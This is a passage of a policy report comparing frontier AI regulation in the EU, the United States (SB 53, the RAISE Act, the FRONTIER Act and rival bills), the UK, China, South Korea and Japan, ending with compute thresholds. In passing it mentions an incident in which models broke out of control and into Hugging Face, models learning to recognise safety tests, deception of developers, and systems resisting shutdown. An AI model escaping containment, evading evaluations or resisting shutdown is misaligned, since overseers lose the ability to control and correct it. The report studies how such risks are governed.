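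Opposition from the US government may affect enforcement more than any of these arguments. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the developers of the most capable models that the EU supervises are American, so the Commission cannot avoid this conflict by choosing its cases carefully. Leicht's prediction that developers would turn to Washington for protection looks plausible, though the pressure has not stopped the Commission from sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

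The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how it might enforce the AI Act. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. An AI case could easily take as long, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the Commission reached a decision.

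## United States: state laws and federal bills

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Members of Congress have published several rival federal bills, some stricter than the EU's AI Act, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

### Three state laws with a common design

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, became the template for other states. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. They did so in 2026. Illinois's governor signed the AI Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026.

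California and New York impose the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it protects the weights from theft. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments.

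The developer chooses its own safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them. A developer that ignores its framework can be fined, which was not true when frameworks were voluntary. It can still change the framework, though California requires it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer with a vague framework also has fewer specific commitments that it could be fined for breaking.

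In an early California dispute, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so a complaint like this has no legal effect unless that office takes it up.

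| State | Dates | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| California | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | 15 days to report a serious incident; fines of up to $1 million per violation; protection for safety staff who report dangers |
| New York | Signed December 2025, amended 2026, applies from January 2027 | 72 hours to report an incident; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations; a new office in the state's financial regulator |
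| Illinois | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Yearly audits by outsiders |

The Illinois audits address a weakness in the California law, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to use any. The public in California therefore relies mostly on the company's own account, plus whatever employees are willing to report. Yearly audits are slow for this industry, though, because a developer could release several models between audits.

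California's incident reporting rules also leave out some near misses. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to produce evidence before anyone is hurt should cover near misses.

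### Orders from the White House

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states whose AI laws they considered too burdensome. Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, but a president cannot repeal one, so California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order.

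Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security that sets up voluntary reviews by federal agencies. According to the Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release.

The reviews seem to have become less voluntary since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year or more before the Illinois audits begin. But a later president could drop all of this as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

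### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft, which Roll Call reported was 269 pages long, covered much besides frontier models, including school lessons, cooling for data centres and people who use AI to impersonate federal officials. It would also have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this restriction would have lasted three years.

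After seven weeks of complaints and advice, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill that covers only frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

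| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million, AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion, AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

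Much of the federal version comes from the states, but it is stricter in places. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning of it. Penalties would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that went a full year without publishing a framework could owe $365 million. Under SB 53, the same failure would cost at most $1 million if a court counted it as a single violation.

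The bill's yearly auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass every year with a framework that required very little of it. Only the very large developers also need a licensed verification organisation, which checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

### When is a risk acceptable?

Unlike the AI Act, the bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer achieves them when its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

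In symbols, let B be the expected benefit of the model, p the chance that it causes a catastrophe despite the safeguards, and L the loss if it does. The model passes if

B > pL

To use invented figures, suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail.

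This approach has an advantage over a fixed limit on risk, which would treat a model that cures diseases the same as one that writes advertisements. The verifier must also count what people would lose without the model.

In the example, the answer under this definition changes when p passes 3%. No existing method can estimate p that precisely, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The benefits are also hard to predict, and a developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. The definition also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though customers and shareholders may receive most of the $30 billion while other people bear most of the risk.

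The definition can even excuse a developer from taking a cheap precaution. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, fifty times its cost. But the model already passes without it, so on a literal reading a verifier need not insist on it. A better rule would require any safeguard whose cost c is less than the expected loss it prevents:

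c < (p₀ − p₁)L

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of catastrophe before and after. American courts apply something like this when they ask whether a company has been negligent. A sensible bill could require both, the first to decide whether a model should be in use at all and the second to decide how carefully.

### Licensed verifiers

An organisation that wants to verify the largest developers would have to apply to the Under Secretary with a plan. The plan must set out the organisation's tests and methods, how it would get a developer to correct problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models change. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.

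Once hired, the verifier gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that response is adequate. If the verifier concludes that new information or an unexpected ability has made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must send a supplemental report within a week of reaching that conclusion.

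The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete, even if the verifier has done nothing wrong. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

This rule is a good answer to one difficulty in regulating models whose abilities keep changing. Ordinary licensing checks whether an organisation follows an accepted method, but under this rule a verifier's business would depend on its method still working. It would therefore have a reason to replace a test that models have learned to recognise before an official notices. The rule's weakness is that verifiers will probably use similar methods. If a new model defeats all of them, the Under Secretary would have to revoke every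 licence at once, when verification is most needed. The bill has no fallback for that, and the very large developers would still have to retain a licensed verifier.

Verifiers would also have unusually strong protection from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because few firms could insure against a trillion-dollar claim. But with this much, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence. The developer also chooses the verifier, and a verifier that wants to be hired again may hesitate to report unfavourable findings. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and has Congress's audit agency report each year on whether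 verifiers are independent.

If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate and the developer disagrees, the bill still requires the developer to describe its planned corrections, and fines it if it gives no answer or a misleading one. The bill contains no general duty to carry out the corrections. The Under Secretary could require them by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, a developer could receive repeated bad reports and keep selling the model.

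### Stopping a model

Under the bill's strongest provision, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if there is no time. The order would lapse after 45 days in most cases. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable only on new evidence. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

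An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, new models trained largely on the original model's outputs. That would stop a company from evading the order by distilling the same abilities into a model with a different name.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Under a literal reading, a model could present an imminent risk today even if the harm were years away. A court might well read the Secretary's power more narrowly, and lawmakers would do better to settle the point themselves. To use the power after the attack on Hugging Face, the Secretary would have had to find that the same models posed a material risk of something far worse.

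The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. At least for such risks, this would replace the administration's informal reviews with a process that a company can see and contest.

### Rival bills

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted the bill to move forward in September with added language on containing models, in response to the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee on 9 September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). A week later, the House had still not voted on any of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

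Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill of their own. They discussed a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Under this standard, which is close to the negligence rule, a developer could not ignore an inexpensive safeguard merely because its model was very useful. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) had expected a bill as early as mid-September, but the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

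In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards, which could be decisive if a dangerous model is already running. Critics noticed that the leaked bill was weaker than the one already before the House, which was embarrassing because Amodei had publicly called for official approval of frontier models.

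Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft of that bill was out by early December, as was Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

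Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. That would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and it is the closest these bills come to the speed limits Amodei has called for.

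The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House, not passed | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides those on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
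| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Published without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate, not passed | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive |
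| Senate negotiators' draft | Talks stalled in September | Government can block unsafe models | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; the company promised to revise the override | Only through a court | Overrides some |

None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Even after enactment, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost at once. Verification under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start no sooner. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed the first verifier the day they were finished, the largest developers would still have another year to hire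 one.

### Should federal law override the states?

The case for an override is that a model is the same product in Chicago and Los Angeles. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, praised it in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for setting uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state" patchwork. Without an override, the largest states can also set policy for the whole country, including people who cannot vote in them.

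The patchwork currently consists of only three laws, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes as closely related. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, though it must send the report to a second office. Differences like this add little expense because the company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. They become expensive when each state wants its own version of the same work. If an outside audit cost $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue could easily pay for three, but fifty would cost $100 million, a fifth of its revenue. States could avoid that by accepting one another's audits, and Congress could require them to do so without abolishing the state laws.

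Opponents of an override want federal law to set a minimum standard. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Their argument is stronger because Congress has done so little. State legislatures imposed their binding duties on frontier developers without waiting for it to act.

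The July bill's override of state laws could temporarily weaken protection even if the federal rules are stronger. The bill doesn't delay the override, so it would presumably take effect when the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. If the override covers SB 53, California could not enforce its own framework duty during that year. Trahan's summary names SB 53 as a target, but the bill blocks state laws that impose "new" obligations, and a court might decide that SB 53's obligations are old. Congress could fix the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

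The July bill's override of state law was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no expiry date, while the June override would have expired after three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer, criminal and civil rights laws. They could not write new rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. That role is useful, but it would not help if the federal rules were wrong. A permanent bar on state experiments is hard to defend given how quickly frontier models have exceeded earlier expectations. A three-year limit would at least force Congress to reconsider the question.

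The narrower version won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement also carried there, Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, while asking for further changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, but it omits the June draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. California's protection for employees would probably survive, since it falls outside the subjects the bill reserves for federal law.

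By December the sponsors of the three newest bills had all dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. The change may lose them Republican support. Obernolte, who argued for uniform national rules in July, had not formally joined the revised version of his own bill, though Trahan said they were still talking.

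## The United Kingdom, China, South Korea, Japan and other countries

The United Kingdom tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. China makes companies register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. South Korea's AI law has a compute threshold, and Japan's AI law has no penalties.

| Country | What a developer must do | Before whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
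| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to models; tests are voluntary | AI Security Institute | None |
| China | Assess and register a public service, control its content, label its output | Cyberspace Administration of China | Correction orders, suspension, fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest, most advanced models and report the results | Ministry of Science and ICT | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
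| Japan | Try to cooperate with government policy | AI Strategy Headquarters and ministries | None, only guidance and advice |

### United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, has more than a hundred technical experts. They test what frontier models can do and try to defeat the models' safeguards. They also run "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do things they could not manage without it. Schwab and colleagues note that developers choose which models to submit and that the institute has no statutory mandate.

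This works as long as the developer and the institute agree. If the institute concluded that a new model would help novices make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, the institute could warn ministers but could not delay the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps of this kind, including the lack of any legal right of access to models, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. The committee wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws on known risks.

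Schwab and colleagues counted twelve binding provisions in British law that are relevant to AI, all in two statutes on online safety and crime. None puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government now wants an international agreement first. Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026). Under it, humans would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says that the target is the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the government has no timetable for its own AI bill.

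A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain has no law on models, so something other than such a law must explain the UK figure, and the EU's other digital laws could account for part of the difference between the UK and EU figures.

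The burden on developers would depend on what the law required. A legal right to the access that cooperative companies already give would add little burden. A power to block releases would be much more likely to make developers withhold models from Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU.

The government has also been adding AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers data centres and essential services such as hospitals and power companies. The bill would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Smith, who opposes what appears to be the same amendment, reads it as far broader. She says ministers could inspect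 AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refuse. A developer might be covered simply because an energy company uses its model.

Both descriptions could be right, since a short clause can create a wide power and leave the details for later. If Smith is right, Britain would gain power over model developers through their customers. That power would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and table a further amendment.

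In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that early laws protecting child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, because it has plenty of inspectors but no law on models for them to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that officials would look at ways to identify and report near misses, which even California's law partly leaves out.

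### China: registration before launch

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so they would not cover AI agents that break out of a test before release.

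If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must assess its security and register it with the authorities. The provider must also use lawfully obtained training data and keep out content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the government. When illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for instance by further training. Officials can inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms.

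The Measures mostly leave penalties to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where no other law applies, officials can warn the company and order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses. The Cyberspace Administration can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Companies had registered 346 generative AI services in China by the end of March 2025. A business that builds an app on a registered model through an API needs only a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. This resembles the argument for checking a shared model once instead of making every downstream company repeat the work.

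The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the tests. Its February 2024 document requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. TC260's requirements became a national standard in 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials look for compliance with it when they review a registration.

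China already requires something like the approval before release that Amodei wants for American models, and applies it to hundreds of services. Its tests have clear pass marks partly because refusals are easier to check than dangerous capabilities. An examiner can see whether a chatbot refused to answer a question on a forbidden topic, but even a thousand such answers would not show whether the model could break into a power company's network.

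China addresses the most serious AI risks mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of human control, the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of open-source models. Developers can consult it when designing safeguards, but it gives officials no separate power to punish those who ignore it.

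China's more recent binding changes also focus on services and their output. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening its oversight of AI risks. It raises the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but its article on AI gives developers no specific duties. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

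The British committee worries about models that this system does not cover. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and the committee expects these models to spread widely because they are cheap and easy to access. The 2023 Measures protect the public in mainland China but impose no duties on a British company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for British customers.

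### South Korea: a threshold with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample that attaches duties to a property of the model itself. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model must also be state of the art and pose a sufficiently severe risk, so the Korean class is narrower than the EU's.

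The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

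According to Schwab and colleagues, the duties to assess risk are worded in terms of dangers to infrastructure, public health, basic rights and financial stability, and do not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A careful developer would presumably assess these too, since the wording is broad enough to include them.

The sanctions are weak. If a developer fails to assess its model, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine the developer only if it disobeys, and the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations would hardly notice a fine that small. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027. The order and the resulting publicity would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

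Developers must have a system for dealing with incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel in the Act or the decree for reporting a serious one to the government. Only voluntary guidelines for financial companies call for such reports. These guidelines improve on most incident rules by calling for a report when an incident with wide effects might happen, rather than only after it has. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for developers of models above the threshold, which might close part of this gap in reporting.

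### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, aims mainly to encourage AI research and use. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI must try to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice. The Act does not impose fines or give officials the power to ban a model.

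Companies may take the guidance more seriously than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, where the guidance never named its target but everyone knew who it was.

Japan also uses government procurement to influence AI developers. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government must complete check sheets about their tests. Agencies verify the system before release and again after a major update to the model. Repeating the check after updates is a good way to deal with changing capabilities. However, the guideline binds only companies that want to sell to the government. The evidence on informal compliance comes from a single interview, and a foreign developer with few Japanese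 customers has less reason to follow a ministry's suggestions.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues studied how common such choices are in nineteen countries and territories plus the EU. They excluded the United States and China because they wanted places with no frontier developer. In June and July 2026 they searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. They used an eight-step procedure to decide whether each document was about general-purpose AI, and recorded when a completed search found nothing.

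Researchers found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Brazil's binding provisions come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, and its general AI bill has been in the legislature for more than three years.

This is a working paper. An AI model helped find and code about 80% of the records. A researcher checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The team relied partly on machine translation for documents in Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German, so some errors may remain.

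The paper's counting method matters more than the use of AI. The paper counts each section of a document once, however strong it is, so a handbook with twenty suggestions outweighs a statute with one strict duty. The 22% figure therefore roughly measures how much of the writing on these models is law, and is little guide to how well anyone is protected. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than a neutral list might.

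Most of the 52 definitions reviewed are a poor basis for rules on capability. Of these, 27 define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". More than two-thirds do not mention the ability to do many different tasks. Singapore's framework, for example, depends on whether a system generates content, so it would cover a small program that draws birthday cards but not a very capable model that only analyses data. Only five of the twenty binding documents contain a definition, compared with nearly half of the rest.

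The gap between what governments recommend and what they require is largest for testing. Only six of 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but a later passage counts Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a requirement. The summary seems more accurate, because Article 30 asks companies that provide "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, to try to get it certified in advance, and a duty to try is hard to enforce. However, South Korea separately requires risk assessments of the largest models, which may be hard to do without testing them.

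Other countries rely on organisations that already oversee those using AI. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI could lose its licence. Government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must check whether an AI system would resist being shut down. These rules can take effect quickly because they don't require a new regulator, but they apply to the bank or agency and seldom to the developer. Their reporting requirements were also written for other problems, so a dangerous failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

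Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an institute or office that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. The weakness that the British committee described is therefore typical of these jurisdictions.

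### Do EU rules spread?

Even if few other countries impose binding rules on AI developers, people outside Europe may still benefit from the EU's rules. Companies sometimes follow EU law everywhere because that is easier than running two systems. This is known as the "Brussels effect", and the usual example is the EU's data protection law. Once companies had rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with it, they saved nothing by keeping a weaker version for other countries.

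Christoph, whose research Schwab and colleagues review, doubts that this will happen with AI, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more detailed documentation only for Europe.

Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees and thinks EU rules could influence frontier models if the rules are specific early enough.

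The two arguments are mostly about different duties. Let E be what a measure costs a developer in the EU, G the cost of applying it everywhere else too, S the cost of keeping a separate version for the EU, and P the profit from the EU market before these costs. The developer can apply the measure everywhere at a cost of E + G, apply it only in the EU at a cost of E + S, or leave the EU and lose P. It will choose to apply the measure everywhere if

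G < S and E + G < P

The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars a year. P is 400.

| Measure | E | G | S | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed documentation | 2 | 1 | 0 | EU only |
| A filter that blocks some requests | 10 | 40 | 2 | EU only |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | 5 | 20 | 100 | Everywhere |
| A change that makes the model much less useful | 150 | 600 | 700 | Leave the EU |

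The second row weakens Iradukunda's argument. Developers put many safeguards outside the model, such as filters and checks on suspicious accounts, and an online service can vary these by country. Changes to training are much more likely to spread to other countries. The last row explains why a stricter rule may protect fewer people abroad, and even fewer in Europe. The finding that developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU suggests that they sometimes stay out of the EU market, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that the AI Act was the reason.

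Testing a model for the EU partly benefits other countries. The developer learns about the model's dangers and may fix some of them everywhere it sells the model. But the government of Kenya, for example, has no right to see the results. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries without their own powers could send incident data to the AI Office, which can question the developer and demand changes. This would give a small country some influence, but the AI Office would decide which problems to pursue.

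EU rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. Other governments have borrowed the AI Act's idea of high-risk uses, although the EU itself has postponed its main requirements for those uses until at least December 2027. No government in the sample outside the EU has adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea comes closest, with its own compute threshold.

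## Which models are covered, and from what moment

South Korea, the EU and California all decide which models are subject to the heaviest duties partly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. Lawmakers use this count as a stand-in for capability, which nobody can observe until the model exists.

### Why laws count training compute

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. The department should aim for a simple test that tells a company, ideally before it starts training, whether the law will cover it, and that people outside the company can check.

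Training compute does well on the first two points. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large run, so it knows the approximate total long before it knows what the model can do. The usual estimate for pre-training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word-pieces in the training text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

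Outsiders who know the hardware can also estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, together they do about 10^25 operations.

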